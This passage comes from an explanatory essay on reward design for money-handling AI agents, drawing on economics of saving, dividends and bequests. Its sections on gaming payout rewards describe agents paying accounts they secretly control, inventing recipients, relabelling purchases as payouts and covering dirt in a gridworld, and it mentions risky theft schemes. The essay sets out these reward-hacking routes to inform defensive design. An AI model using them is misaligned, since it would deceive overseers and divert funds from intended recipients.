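Another option is to keep the fixed last step and reward the agent for the money it has left, so that it learns to provide for later work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty for a planner who picks a final year without knowing whether the world will end then. To decide how much to leave, the planner has to judge how useful the leftover resources would be after that year. For an artificial agent, this judgment would bring back a bequest weight, which rewards keeping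 money.

### Precautionary saving

So far the agent has known its future costs. Suppose it has 100 coins for two periods, with no growth or discounting, and its reward in each period is the logarithm of what it spends. In the second period it must also pay a bill, which earns no reward. If the bill is certain to be 20 coins, the agent sets aside 20 for it and spends 40 in each period.

Now suppose the bill is either 40 coins or nothing, with equal chances, so the average is still 20. If the agent spent 40 coins in the first period, it would have either 20 or 60 to spend in the second. An extra coin in the second period would add about 1/20 to its reward in the bad case and 1/60 in the good case, which averages 1/30. An extra coin spent in the first period would add only 1/40, so the agent should keep more. The best plan is to spend 35.5 coins in the first period, and the 4.5 coins held back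 from the original 40 are precautionary saving.

The effect occurs only if an extra coin gains value faster and faster as spending falls, as it does for every constant R above zero. If its value rose at a constant rate instead, the agent would still spend 40 coins.

A small risk of a large bill can reduce early spending far more than a certain bill of the same average size. Suppose the bill is 90 coins with a probability of 1%, and otherwise nothing. The average bill is 0.9 coins, and an agent certain to pay that amount would spend 49.6 coins in the first period. With the uncertain bill, it spends only 9.9. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the agent always keeps more than 90 coins, however unlikely the bill is. The same is true for any R of 1 or more.

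This agent isn't hoarding, and if no bill arrives it spends the remaining 90.1 coins in the second period. But if a new bill could arrive in every period, the agent would hold a large reserve for most of its life. The example also assumes that the agent can't borrow or buy insurance. An operator who promised to cover emergencies would remove the reason for the reserve, which may be easier than working out how large the reserve should be.

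### The case for patient philanthropy

Some people argue that charitable funds should behave much like the patient agent. The economist Philip Trammell made this case in an interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). Most investors are impatient and demand a higher return for waiting. If investments return 7% a year while the cost of doing a given amount of good rises by 5%, a funder who doesn't mind when the good happens can do about 2% more good for each year they wait. Trammell gives the example of land, where a hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning outright, so a patient buyer can get the use of the land after the first century for about 10% of the price.

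Trammell also expects later donors to know more about what works and to have some unusually good opportunities to give, but the argument doesn't support waiting forever. If impact is logarithmic in spending and the present is a fairly typical time, Trammell's rule is to pay out a share of assets each year equal to the philanthropic discount rate. This rate is the sum of the yearly risks that humanity dies out, someone seizes the fund, or its managers drift from its purpose. If the risks total 1%, the fund pays out 1% and invests the rest. The logarithmic agent follows the same rule, but its discount rate comes from impatience instead of risk.

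Trammell estimated that effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, was spending about 5% of its assets a year, and thought this was a little high. This conclusion was tentative: Trammell saw about a one in three chance of deciding within five years that the advice should have been to save less.

One objection is that good opportunities may rise in price faster than money grows. Wiblin and colleagues discuss a charity that depends on service workers whose wages rise quickly, and Trammell agrees that it should hire them while they are cheap. Even *A simple case for patient philanthropy* says there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. Benefits can also compound, since a child who stays healthy today may earn more and help others later.

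Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, considers a donor with $10 billion who could give it all away now through GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people. The recipients could invest the money at 7% themselves. If they would rather spend it, holding it in a fund on their behalf overrides their choice. Waiting could still be better if people are too impatient for their own good or give too little weight to their descendants, but that claim is much more contentious than the arithmetic of compound interest.

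There is also some evidence that long-lived funds drift away from spending. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* finds that the share of its assets a foundation spends each year falls by about 7% when its donor dies. Because the timing of a death is fairly random, the paper attributes the fall to the loss of the donor's oversight, which leaves managers freer to run the foundation for their own comfort and security.

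These objections are mostly to the numbers that go into the logarithmic rule, not to the rule itself. Raising the yearly risk from 1% to 5% makes the recommended payout five times as large, so a fund earning 5% stops growing. Nobody has measured these risks well over centuries, so the practical case for very low payouts seems weak. Still, an artificial agent rewarded for payouts could give similar reasons for holding its money, and holding it could be the best choice under that reward.

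### Why the agent still gains from acquiring more

A reward for spending mainly affects how an agent uses its money, and has much less effect on how much money it wants. As long as extra spending earns some reward, the agent benefits from extra wealth. For the logarithmic agent with a 1% discount rate and no end date, doubling its wealth adds about 69 units of lifetime reward, whether it starts with a hundred coins or a million.

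Suppose one agent earns reward only for spending and another only for final wealth, and both have the same wealth and the same R. Each can take a gamble that immediately either doubles or halves its wealth. With R = 1, both accept if the chance of doubling is above 50%. With R = 2, both require more than 67%. In Merton's solution, switching between the two objectives changes only the multiplier on the value of wealth, which doesn't affect whether the gamble is worth taking.

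An agent rewarded for spending and one rewarded for final wealth can act differently when a scheme has other drawbacks or pays off late. A windfall on the last day is worth little to the agent rewarded for spending, because it has no time left to spend it. If the scheme is a theft and the agent is caught, the operator might shut it down. An agent rewarded for final wealth might then lose everything, but one rewarded for spending would keep the reward it had already earned, so it could be more willing to take the risk.

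A satiation point, beyond which extra spending adds no reward, would remove the incentive to keep acquiring. Suppose the reward stops rising at 5 coins a year. At a guaranteed return of 5%, 100 coins pay for this forever, and the agent gains nothing from having more. But it also gains nothing from giving away a surplus. With 200 coins, it would earn 10 a year, spend 5 and lose nothing by letting the other 5 pile up. If its returns or costs were uncertain, extra coins would become useful again as a reserve.

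A reward for spending leads to less accumulation if it has an upper limit that the agent can approach but never reach. Ramsey called such a limit "Bliss", and a nation in his model keeps saving to get closer to it. Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which researchers have tried to train into language models, has such a limit. By Groth's formula, a patient CARA agent with no end date spends the interest on its wealth minus a fixed amount. With a 5% return, a 1% discount rate and a risk aversion of 1 (measured per coin of yearly spending), that amount is 0.8 coins a year. An agent that starts with 100 coins has 140 after 50 years, while the logarithmic agent has 739. Every 14 extra coins halve the value of the next coin to the CARA agent. At 240 coins, another coin is worth about a thousandth of what it was worth at 100, so even a small drawback or risk would outweigh the gain from acquiring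 it.

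## Which reward signals pay an agent to keep money

Merton's objective gives explicit weights to spending and final wealth. Developers of artificial agents usually write a reward for each step instead, and the agent's objective is the sum of those rewards. If the reward at each step is profit, the sum rewards the agent for holding money. Rewarding payouts can have the same effect if the developer defines payouts loosely.

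### Adding up profit step by step

A trading agent's reward is often the change in its wealth at each step, as in the FinRL contests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading* (2025) and the basic version of *Financial Context-Rich Strategy for Actor-Critic based Agents* (2026) both use this reward.

Let W_0 be the agent's wealth at the start, W_t its wealth after step t, and T the last step. The rewards are W_1 − W_0, then W_2 − W_1, and so on up to W_T − W_(T−1). Every balance between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these balances cancel and the total is

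W_T − W_0.

The agent can't change W_0, so a reward for profit at each step is a terminal-wealth objective.

Discounting prevents the balances from cancelling completely. If the first reward counts in full and each later one is multiplied by another factor of delta (δ), W_t enters the total once with weight δ^(t−1) and once with weight −δ^t. What remains is (1 − δ) × δ^(t−1), which is positive. The total becomes

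δ^(T−1) × W_T − W_0 + (1 − δ) × [W_1 + δW_2 + … + δ^(T−2) × W_(T−1)].

With discounting, the agent also earns reward for the balance it holds after each step before the last. Suppose its wealth goes from 100 coins to 120, then 90, then 130, and delta is 0.9. The changes are 20, −30 and 40, which discounting turns into 20, −27 and 32.4, for a total of 25.4. The formula gives the same total if we take the discounted final balance of 105.3, subtract the starting balance of 100, and add 0.1 × (120 + 81) = 20.1 for the two balances in between.

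In an episode of 100 steps with delta at 0.99, the final balance carries only 37% of the weight, and the earlier balances carry the rest. An agent trained this way has a reason to delay any payment it can't avoid. Suppose it has 100 coins that don't grow and must give away 20 within three steps, with delta at 0.9. Paying on the first step lowers its score by 20 points, but paying on the third lowers it by only 16.2.

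*When News Gets Old* (Song and Xiang, 2026) rewards a trading agent with the change in the logarithm of its wealth. The same sums apply with the logarithm in place of wealth, and money paid out still earns no reward.

### Rewards that cancel out completely

Developers sometimes use reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to do this without changing which policy is best. The developer gives every situation a number, called its potential, and at each step adds delta times the new situation's potential, minus the old situation's potential. Without knowing more about the environment, the developer can't be sure that other additions will leave the best policy unchanged.

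The proof uses the same cancellation, as Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains. If the potential is the agent's wealth, the extra reward at each step is δW_t − W_(t−1), and the total over T steps is

δ^T × W_T − W_0.

If the task has no last step and wealth is bounded, discounting shrinks the first term to zero. Every policy then collects the same extra reward, −W_0. A developer could add this signal to a reward for payouts to give the agent early feedback when it earns money, without making wealth a goal.

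Ordinary profit differs from the shaping reward only in leaving out the δ in front of W_t, so it is larger by (1 − δ) × W_t at every step. With δ at 0.99, the agent gets a bonus of 0.01 points per step for each coin it holds.

An episode with a fixed end needs one more correction. The term δ^T × W_T doesn't disappear, and it depends on what the agent does, so *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that maximizing the shaped total is no longer the same as maximizing the original one. The usual remedy is to set the final potential to zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the previous step, but no step follows the last one to subtract the final potential.

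Without this correction, a reward for payouts would give the agent almost no incentive to pay out. Suppose the agent earns one point per coin paid out, plus the shaping reward. A coin it pays out on the last step is worth δ^(T−1) points, and a coin it keeps is worth δ^T. If δ is 0.99, paying out the coin is worth only about 1% more than keeping it.

### Profit before and after payouts

"Profit" can mean two different things once an agent can pay money out. Companies normally deduct charitable donations before calculating profit, but they pay dividends to shareholders out of profit afterwards. Suppose an agent starts with 100 coins, earns 10 and then decides whether to pay out 20.

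| What earns reward | Reward if it pays nothing | Reward if it pays 20 | Effect of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit after payouts (change in balance) | 10 | −10 | −20 |
| Profit before payouts | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Payouts only | 0 | 20 | +20 |

Counting profit before payouts removes the penalty for giving money away, but it gives the agent no reason to do so. If the 20 coins would have earned another 2 on the next step, the agent loses those 2 points by paying them out. It should therefore keep its money as long as money earns anything, and on the last step paying doesn't change its reward. Only the reward in the last row gives the agent a reason to pay money out.

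### What counts as a payout

A rule that gives credit for every outgoing transfer would be easy to exploit. A usable rule has to state who may receive the money, what for, and who confirms the transfer. For example, a grant fund could give its agent credit only if the recipient is on a list that the agent can't edit, the trustees have approved the project, and the recipient confirms to the trustees that the money arrived.

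Without a rule about who receives the money, an agent rewarded for spending can keep its money by paying itself. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) models two people and an AI agent who pass around a single unit of money. The AI agent earns 1,000 points if it spends the unit on its own services and 30 if it buys from either person, so it always buys from itself and never gives up the money. One of the people would get 100 points from the AI agent's services and only 5 from the other person's. But that person can buy from the AI agent only once, because the agent then keeps the money, while money spent on the other person comes back two steps later. Buying from the other person is the better plan if delta, the discount factor per step, is above about 0.975.

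Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, prove a more general result for two agents, human or artificial, that share a fixed amount of money. It is always an equilibrium for each agent to spend only on itself, because money spent on the other would never return. Even if the other agent spends all its money on the first, the first ends up with only half of the total in the long run if it does the same, but with all of it if it spends only on itself. Buying from the other agent is therefore worthwhile only if it at least doubles the reward per coin. These results depend on rewards that the models assume, and nobody trained an agent in either paper, but they show that a reward for spending can favour keeping money when an agent's purchases from itself count.

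In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained an agent that exploited a similar gap. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which contain dirt. Its job is to carry the dirt to a bin, but its reward comes from a sensor that only counts cells without visible dirt, so covering dirt with a rug counts as much as removing it. After 500 training episodes, the robot covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none.

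Osei then subtracted two points each time the robot covered dirt, and two more if it was still carrying a piece when the episode ended, and added examples of honest cleaning. The new robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. It was still carrying a third at the end, so the penalty hadn't fully stopped it from holding on to dirt. The examples mattered too. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote them in the robot's memory, and its performance fell back towards that of the first robot.

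In this small world, the sensor's count of removed dirt equals the dirt delivered plus the number of penalised acts. A developer could try to write a similar equation for money, in which recorded payouts equal real payouts plus transfers to the agent's own accounts plus money that never arrived. Osei's equation is exact because only three things can happen to dirt the robot handles. Money can be diverted or lost in many more ways, and a payout rule could penalise only the ones its developer had thought of.

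### How an agent could game a payout reward

An agent rewarded for spending could send 100 coins to an account it secretly controls, earn 100 points, send the coins back and repeat. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a well-known case of this kind in reinforcement learning. A simulated cyclist was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalized for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

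Subtracting a point for every coin that comes back is one remedy, but it isn't enough when rewards are discounted. If delta is 0.99 and the money returns after 50 steps, the subtracted point counts for only 0.61, so the agent still gains about 0.4 points per coin. The penalty would have to grow with the delay, to about 1.65 points here. It would also give honest agents a reason not to ask for unspent grants back.

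An approved list of recipients is a stronger protection, but someone has to maintain it, and worthy applicants who aren't on it will miss out. It also doesn't stop a recipient from secretly returning part of the money. Audits help only if the penalties are large enough. If auditors catch one false payout in five and cancel its reward, the fine must be more than four points per coin for cheating to lose points on average.

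An agent rewarded for paying out money might buy computing power, equipment or a share in a supplier and report the purchase as a payout. The money has left its account, but the agent still controls something it can use or sell. The remedy is to give no credit for anything that remains useful to the agent. Good investments would still bring it reward later, when they fund more payouts. But if the episode ends before then, the agent will invest too little. Some spending is also hard to classify, such as a grant to a programmer whose software the agent will use.

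Rewarding spending can encourage waste. If every coin paid out earns one point, an agent that pays 150 coins for work that costs 100 earns 50 points more than if it had paid the right price. A developer could reward the results of a payout instead of its size, but results may take years to appear and are harder to measure than a transfer. The developer could also reward each additional coin to the same recipient less, so that the agent gains little from overpaying one of them, but this gives the agent a reason to invent recipients. If the reward is the natural logarithm of one plus the grant, a grant of 100 coins earns 4.6 points, while ten grants of 10 coins to the same person under ten names earn 24.

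An agent that earns nothing for what it leaves behind should sell everything of value before the last step. Suppose it runs a shop that makes 10 coins per step and has equipment worth 50 coins second-hand. The working shop is worth 200 coins to a new owner who wants a return of 5% per step. The agent would still sell the equipment for 50 and pay out the proceeds, because it earns nothing from the shop after the episode ends.

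A small reward for final value can prevent this. At 0.3 points per coin, leaving the shop intact is worth 60 points, more than the 50 from selling up. The agent still prefers to pay out its cash, because a coin paid out earns a full point. But this works only when the reward for payouts is linear. Suppose the agent earns the logarithm of what it pays out on the last step, plus 0.02 points for each coin it keeps. It should then pay out 50 coins, because each further coin would earn less than 0.02 points. An agent with 200 coins would keep 150, and one with 1,000 would keep 950. The developer could limit the credit to what the business needs to keep running, but would then have to decide how much that is.

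Debts make the problem worse when the agent doesn't have to repay them. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose budget is the reward it has collected so far, and which must stop when the budget reaches zero. The agent can never lose more than it has, so someone else bears the rest of a large loss. In one example, an assistant has a budget of 10 points and one answer left to give. A moderate answer gains 10 points with a probability of 90% and otherwise loses 20, for an average gain of 7. A very detailed answer gains 10 with a probability of 95% and otherwise loses 100, for an average gain of 4.5. But because the assistant itself can lose at most 10, its own average gain is 8 from the moderate answer and 9 from the detailed one, so it picks the detailed answer.

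An agent rewarded for payouts could exploit the same limit by paying out its cash shortly before its bills fall due. The remedy is to allow payouts only after the agent has set aside money for what it owes. That requires an estimate of future bills, and a cautious estimate would leave a large balance in the account.

### The dividend problem

Since 1957, when the statistician Bruno de Finetti posed the problem, actuaries have studied how large a balance an agent should keep if it is rewarded only for payouts. An insurer can pay its surplus to shareholders as dividends or hold it against future claims. De Finetti proposed that it should maximize the expected total of discounted dividends until ruin. Loeffen (2008) reports in *On optimality of the barrier strategy in de Finetti's dividend problem* that de Finetti proved a barrier strategy is best if the surplus rises or falls by one unit at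 each step. Under this strategy, the company keeps a fixed reserve and pays out everything above it.

Suppose a company gains one coin with a probability of 60% at each step and otherwise loses one, and it fails if it can't cover a loss. It starts with 2 coins, and delta is 0.95. If it pays out both coins at once and then every coin it gains, its expected reward is 3.33 points. If it keeps the 2 coins as a reserve and pays out everything above that, its expected reward is 3.71 points, the highest possible. If it requires a reserve of 10 coins, its expected reward is only 1.07 points because the first dividend comes too late. Raising delta to 0.99 gives later payouts more weight, and the best reserve rises to 8 coins.

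The reward here is linear, one point per coin. When money grew in proportion to the balance, a linear reward led the agent either to spend everything at once or to wait until the end. In the dividend problem, the company's income doesn't depend on its balance. Extra coins only protect it from ruin, and each one adds less protection than the one before, so at some point it is better to pay them out. This seems closer than Merton's model to an agent running a shop, since a shop can usually sell only so much, however much cash it has.

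*When are dividend barriers optimal?* (Miao, 2026) studies the problem with a fixed end date. On that date the company pays out its whole remaining reserve, like Merton's agent with no bequest. Before then, a barrier that may vary over time is always best if claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance that a claim grows further doesn't depend on how large it already is. For each of the other distributions in the class Miao considers, a barrier isn't the best strategy at some premiums and discount rates. The company should then pay out a small surplus in full but keep part of a larger one. An overseer might think that such a company had begun to hoard as it grew richer, even though it was following the best plan for paying dividends.

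The right reserve can also depend heavily on the details of the business. In one of Loeffen's examples, an insurer takes in 21.4 coins a year and pays claims that average 20, and its surplus also has random fluctuations. When their volatility rises from 1.4 to 2, the candidate for the best reserve jumps from about 0.4 coins to 10.5. Loeffen's conditions for a barrier to be the best plan hold only at the higher volatility. An overseer would find it hard to judge from the balance alone whether an agent in this position was holding too much.

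The basic pattern holds under some practical restrictions. *Balancing Shareholder Value and Financial Stability under a Reduced-Form Liquidation Model* (2026) finds that a barrier is still best when dividends are forbidden below a solvency level. If the rate of payment is capped, the best policy is usually to pay at the maximum rate above a threshold and nothing below it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Dividend Optimization in Partially Observed Regime-Switching Diffusion Model*, Gao, Lv and He (2026) trained a program on this version without giving it data on whether business conditions were good or bad. The average value of its learned policies closely matched a numerical benchmark. For a simpler model, *Reinforcement Learning for optimal dividend problem under diffusion model* (2023) proves that repeatedly improving a policy leads to the best one. A learning program can therefore find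 a sensible reserve, at least in simulations where every dividend is real and counted correctly.

### Charging for balances and capping them

A developer could subtract points for holding money instead of rewarding payouts. On its own, this penalty gives the agent a reason to get rid of money but no reason to care where it goes. Losing 20 coins on a bad trade would reduce the penalty as much as giving them to an applicant.

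A charge on held coins makes more sense alongside a reward for payouts, where it works like extra discounting. With linear reward, a discount factor (delta) of 0.99 and 2% growth per step, an agent gains about 0.98 points by holding 100 coins for one more step, so it waits until the end to pay out. A charge of one point per step for every 100 coins held outweighs that gain, so the agent pays out at once.

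The drawback is that the same charge applies to useful reserves. The company with a 60% chance of gaining a coin shows how large this effect can be. With delta at 0.99, and starting from a full reserve, it does best as follows:

| Charge per step for every 100 coins held | Best reserve | Average number of steps until ruin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 coins | 517 |
| 1 point | 6 coins | 206 |
| 5 points | 2 coins | 21 |

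A charge that looks small can therefore greatly shorten the life of a business. Exempting a basic reserve would avoid this, but the developer would again need to know how large the reserve should be.

A cap limits how much money an agent can hold, instead of penalizing it for holding money. For the same company, a cap of 8 coins or more changes nothing if the agent already follows the best policy. If the company starts with 2 coins, a cap of 2 coins cuts its expected reward from 11.7 points to 6.0. A cap that is too high is probably better than one that is too low, because it still limits how much an agent can pile up if its training has gone wrong.

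Osei also compares penalties with limits. A penalty only discourages the robot from covering dirt, whereas ending the episode after a fixed number of such acts would guarantee that the sensor's count never exceeded the true count by more than that number. Osei proved this guarantee but tested only the penalty. A bank could similarly enforce a cap on money by automatically transferring any excess to an approved cause. The cap would hold regardless of what the agent had learned to want. Legal payout minimums for foundations are also imposed from outside, though they regulate spending instead of balances.

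However, a cap doesn't give the agent a reason to cooperate. An agent rewarded for its net worth could get around a cap on cash by buying inventory it doesn't need or paying suppliers years in advance. If the cap covers all its assets, somebody has to value them. If the agent can open accounts in other names, the cap fails as a careless payout reward does, because nobody knows which money the agent controls.

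## What household saving shows about bequests and wealth as an end

An overseer who sees only an agent's balance has to guess why the agent is keeping the money. Economists have the same problem with retired people, many of whom die with large savings. Surveys record what they own and spend, but their motives are harder to observe, so researchers mostly infer them from behaviour.

### Slow spending in retirement

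In the life-cycle model, economists' standard account of saving, people build up wealth while they work and spend it after they retire. American data on retirees fit this model poorly. *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?* (De Nardi, French and colleagues, 2021) uses AHEAD, a survey that began in 1993 with people aged 70 or older. Among couples with both partners alive, median wealth rose until almost age 90 in the top third by income and didn't fall in the other two thirds. Single people ran down their savings, but those with middle or high incomes did so slowly.

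Part of this pattern arises because rich people tend to live longer. The poorer members of a survey tend to die first, so the median wealth of the survivors goes up even if nobody saves. De Nardi, French and Jones (2009), in *Why do the Elderly Save?*, found that ignoring this effect would understate by more than half how fast 74-year-olds run down their wealth.

People also don't know when they will die, so they can't plan to spend their last dollar on their last day, as Merton's agent does. An annuity, which pays an income for life in return for a sum up front, would largely solve this problem. Yet only about 5% of American retirees buy one, according to *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks* (Lockwood, 2018). The rich rely on annuities least. *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (Carroll, 2000) counts public pensions and the family home as annuities, and finds that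 the average household over 65 held about 55% of its wealth in them, compared with 10% for the richest 1%.

### Bequests as a luxury

One explanation is that people want to leave money to their heirs, and that this wish matters more as they get richer. De Nardi (2004), in *Wealth Inequality and Intergenerational Links*, simulated an economy in which bequests and earning ability link parents and children. Deliberate bequests could account for very large estates in this economy, but accidental bequests, the money people had meant to spend before they died, could not do so alone.

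Merton's bequest function doesn't capture this difference between rich and poor. With the same R for spending and final wealth, all agents leave the same share of their money. De Nardi and colleagues instead write the value of leaving e dollars as

θ(e + k)^(1−R) / (1 − R).

Here θ (theta) sets the strength of the bequest motive, and k makes bequests a luxury. In Merton's version k is zero, so the first dollar left behind is infinitely valuable and everyone leaves something. With a positive k, the first dollar has finite value, and a poor person is better off spending it.

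The 2009 study estimated these numbers for single retirees in AHEAD using the method of simulated moments. The researchers guessed values for R, the discount factor, θ, k and a few other unknowns, and worked out the best plan for people with those preferences. They then simulated many retirees with the ages, incomes and health histories of real ones. They compared the simulated median wealth in each age and income group with the median in the survey, and adjusted their guesses until the two matched as closely as possible.

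The simulated retirees saved mainly for medical costs. Average out-of-pocket costs rose from $1,100 a year at age 75 to $9,200 at 95, or $15,800 for the top fifth by income. In this top group, median wealth fell from $170,000 at age 74 to $130,000 at 84, both in the survey and in the model. Without medical costs, the model predicted a fall to $60,000. Making the costs predictable without changing their average changed the results little. The simulated retirees were therefore saving mostly for bills they expected to face if they lived long enough, and less for the risk of an unusually large one.

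The model fitted the data about equally well with and without a bequest motive. This is weak evidence against such a motive, because the standard errors of θ and k were larger than the estimates themselves, and the sample contained few people rich enough to reveal a taste for bequests as a luxury good.

### A different answer from the same data

In *Why Do the Elderly Save?*, Kaji and Manresa (2025) applied another method to the same model and survey. They trained a neural network to tell real retirees from simulated ones and adjusted the preferences in the model to make the two as hard as possible to tell apart. They also gave the network each person's sex and health history.

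Changes in health help distinguish saving for medical costs from saving for a bequest. A rich man who falls ill is less likely to reach 95, when medical costs are highest, but he can still leave a bequest. If he keeps his money anyway, a bequest motive becomes the more likely reason. In the survey, higher-income men whose health worsened ran down their savings much faster than men who stayed healthy, which suggests that part of the money was for later costs.

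The new estimates imply that removing the bequest motive would lower people's wealth shortly before death by 14% to 19%, depending on income group. The 2009 estimates imply a fall of at most 2%. The difference comes mostly from k. Under both sets of estimates, someone certain to die at the end of the year would spend everything up to a threshold and leave 88 cents of each further dollar. In Merton's terms, that is a bequest weight of about seven years for money above the threshold. But the threshold is about $36,200 in the 2009 estimates and only $1,300 in the new ones. If that person had $30,000, they would leave nothing under the 2009 estimates and about $25,200 under the new ones.

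The new estimates may not be better for every income group. Kaji and Manresa fixed the minimum living standard that the government guarantees at $4,500 a year, while the earlier study estimated it at about $2,700. Their model matches wealth in the second-lowest income group much better than the earlier model did. But in the top group it predicts 29% more wealth than people had before death, so it may overstate how much the better-off save for their heirs.

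### What insurance choices add

Fear of nursing home costs and the wish to leave a bequest both make people save more, but they affect the demand for insurance differently. A year in an American nursing home cost about $84,000 in 2010, and long-term care insurance pays part of such bills. A retiree who saves only out of fear of these costs should be keen to buy a policy, because it would free those savings for spending. A retiree who also values bequests loses less by going without insurance, since the heirs will get the savings if the retiree never needs care.

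Lockwood used this difference to separate the motives by fitting a model to both the wealth and the insurance of single retirees in the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of Americans over 50. Among those in their seventies at the start, 5.6% owned a policy. The model predicted 4.3% with a bequest motive and 15.3% without one. When Lockwood fitted the model to median wealth alone, it matched about as well without a bequest motive but predicted that 40% would own insurance.

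The model also shows how much money people can leave without wanting to. Suppose a healthy woman of 67 has $200,000, a yearly income of $20,000 and no insurance. If she doesn't care about leaving a bequest, she will save as much as real retirees do only if she has a very strong fear of running out of money. She then leaves about $103,600 on average, more than half of her starting wealth, and would pay almost $98,000 to be able to buy insurance at market prices. With the bequest motive Lockwood estimated, she leaves only about $51,600, and someone would have to pay her $7,400 to take out a policy.

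People may also go without insurance because they expect their family to look after them, never plan ahead, or count on Medicaid, the public programme that covers care for people with little money. Insurers would also reject 12% to 23% of 65-year-olds. Lockwood replies that most of these reasons apply mainly to people with little wealth, and that it is hard to find any group, even among the rich, in which more than 30% own a policy. The model without bequests still fitted badly when Lockwood raised the ownership rate in the data to 15%. Together, these points make a good case that some bequest motive exists, but its estimated size depends on people choosing insurance sensibly.

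### Savers with and without children

If people save for their heirs, parents should hold on to more of their wealth than childless people do. The economist Michael Hurd tested this in the 1980s and, according to Kopczuk and Lupton's *To Leave or Not to Leave* (2007), found that parents ran down their wealth faster, even after adjusting for differences in initial income and wealth. In the more recent AHEAD data, De Nardi and colleagues found almost no difference in wealth growth between the two groups.

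These comparisons rely on whether people have children to identify who has a bequest motive. But a childless person may want to leave money to a niece or a charity, and some parents may not care about leaving anything. Kopczuk and Lupton instead assumed that single retirees fall into two groups, one with a bequest motive and one without, and treated each person's group as unknown. They used the spending of about 1,575 households to estimate each group's size and spending rule at the same time.

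About three quarters of the households behaved as if they had a bequest motive, and these households spent about 25% less on average. Kopczuk and Lupton estimated that all the households in the sample together would leave 78% of their wealth at death, and that the bequest motive accounted for 53% of that amount, or about 41% of their total wealth. Having children was only a marginally significant predictor of being in the group with the motive.

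However, the method only identifies people who spend unusually little for their means. Kopczuk and Lupton acknowledge that it can't distinguish a bequest motive from a wish for status or a fear of medical bills. They argue that medical bills are an unlikely explanation, because people who expected higher medical costs were no more likely to spend like members of the saving group, but this doesn't rule out a wish for status.

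When one member of a couple dies, the household's wealth falls by $160,000 on average, and De Nardi and colleagues found that most of the drop is money going to heirs other than the surviving spouse. People evidently want to give this money to someone, but they may have saved it for their own old age and decided later who should get what was left.

### Wealth valued for itself

Carroll argues that neither future spending nor heirs can explain the behaviour of the very rich. The evidence comes mostly from four waves, between 1983 and 1995, of the Survey of Consumer Finances, an American survey that includes some very wealthy households. Even with a discount rate of zero, a life-cycle model with uncertain income predicted far less wealth than the richest 1% had. Their average wealth also did not noticeably decline after age 65.

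Heirs seem to matter little in these people's own accounts of their saving. Only 2% of the richest households named leaving an inheritance as their main reason for saving. Among the wealthy elderly, 23% of those with children said they had spent more than their income that year, compared with essentially none of those without. The childless group was very small, and stated motives can be unreliable. But Carroll also used tax records on people who died in 1982 to calculate that the childless had left almost exactly as much as parents.

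Carroll's explanation is a model that puts wealth directly into the utility function, so that holding money is rewarding in itself. The value of an extra dollar of wealth falls more slowly than the value of an extra dollar of spending. In the simplest version, a person divides a lifetime's wealth, w, between spending, c, and money kept, to maximise

−1/c + ln(w − c + 1).

The first term is a reward for spending with R = 2, and the second is a logarithmic reward for wealth. The added 1 makes wealth a luxury, as k does for bequests. A person with 1 unit of wealth spends all of it, a person with 11 units spends 3, and a person with 109 spends 10, so the share kept rises from 0% to 73% and then 91%.

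Taxing bequests has little effect on how much the richest people in this model spend. If the tax rises from 40% to 80%, the person with 109 units spends 10.2 instead of 10.0. With a logarithmic reward, a proportional tax lowers the reward by the same amount whether the bequest is large or small, so it gives a rich person almost no reason to leave less. A percentage charge on the closing balance would have similarly little effect on an artificial agent rewarded for the logarithm of that balance.

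Several motives would produce this behaviour. Wealth can bring power or status, and some rich people intend to give it away. Others use it to measure their success, like the oil magnate H. L. Hunt, who called money "just a way of keeping score". Carroll concedes that these motives have almost the same implications for saving. Large gifts don't show which motive someone had either. *Utility from Accumulation* argues that people who enjoy holding wealth will tend to save more than others and, in the long run, give more too.

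A good fit is also less convincing because such models are flexible. *The spirit of capitalism and savings behavior* treats life-cycle saving and saving for bequests as special cases of a model with wealth in the utility function, so the broader model always fits the data at least as well as either of them.

### Why the same balance can serve different goals

Economists call this an identification problem, because data can't distinguish between motives that predict the same behavior. In the earlier two-period example, a 1% chance of a 90-coin bill led an agent to spend 9.9 of its 100 coins in the first period and keep 90.1. An agent with the same logarithmic reward and no risk of a bill does the same if it gives its bequest 8.1 times the weight of one period's spending.

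An overseer would see no difference between the two agents after the first period, and could tell them apart only once the danger of a bill had passed. If no bill arrives, the first agent then spends all 90.1 coins, while the second spends another 9.9 and leaves 80.2. For retired people, the danger of medical bills often lasts until death.

A saver can also have both motives, covering medical costs and leaving a bequest. In the model of couples and singles by De Nardi and colleagues, removing medical costs lowers average wealth by 3.1%, and removing bequest motives lowers it by 14.8%. Removing both lowers it by 42.5%, far more than the sum of the two. The same savings can pay for care if the owner needs it and go to the heirs if not, so either motive alone is enough for people to keep much of their savings. Nobody can therefore divide a household's wealth neatly into a medical share and a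 bequest share.

Borella, De Nardi and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Households Save and Work?*, extended this kind of model to the whole of adult life for Americans born between 1941 and 1945. Medical costs mattered more in their results, accounting for 13.1% of wealth, because people could start preparing for them while still working. The estimates for bequest motives vary widely:

| Study | People | Share of wealth due to bequest motives |
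|---|---|---|
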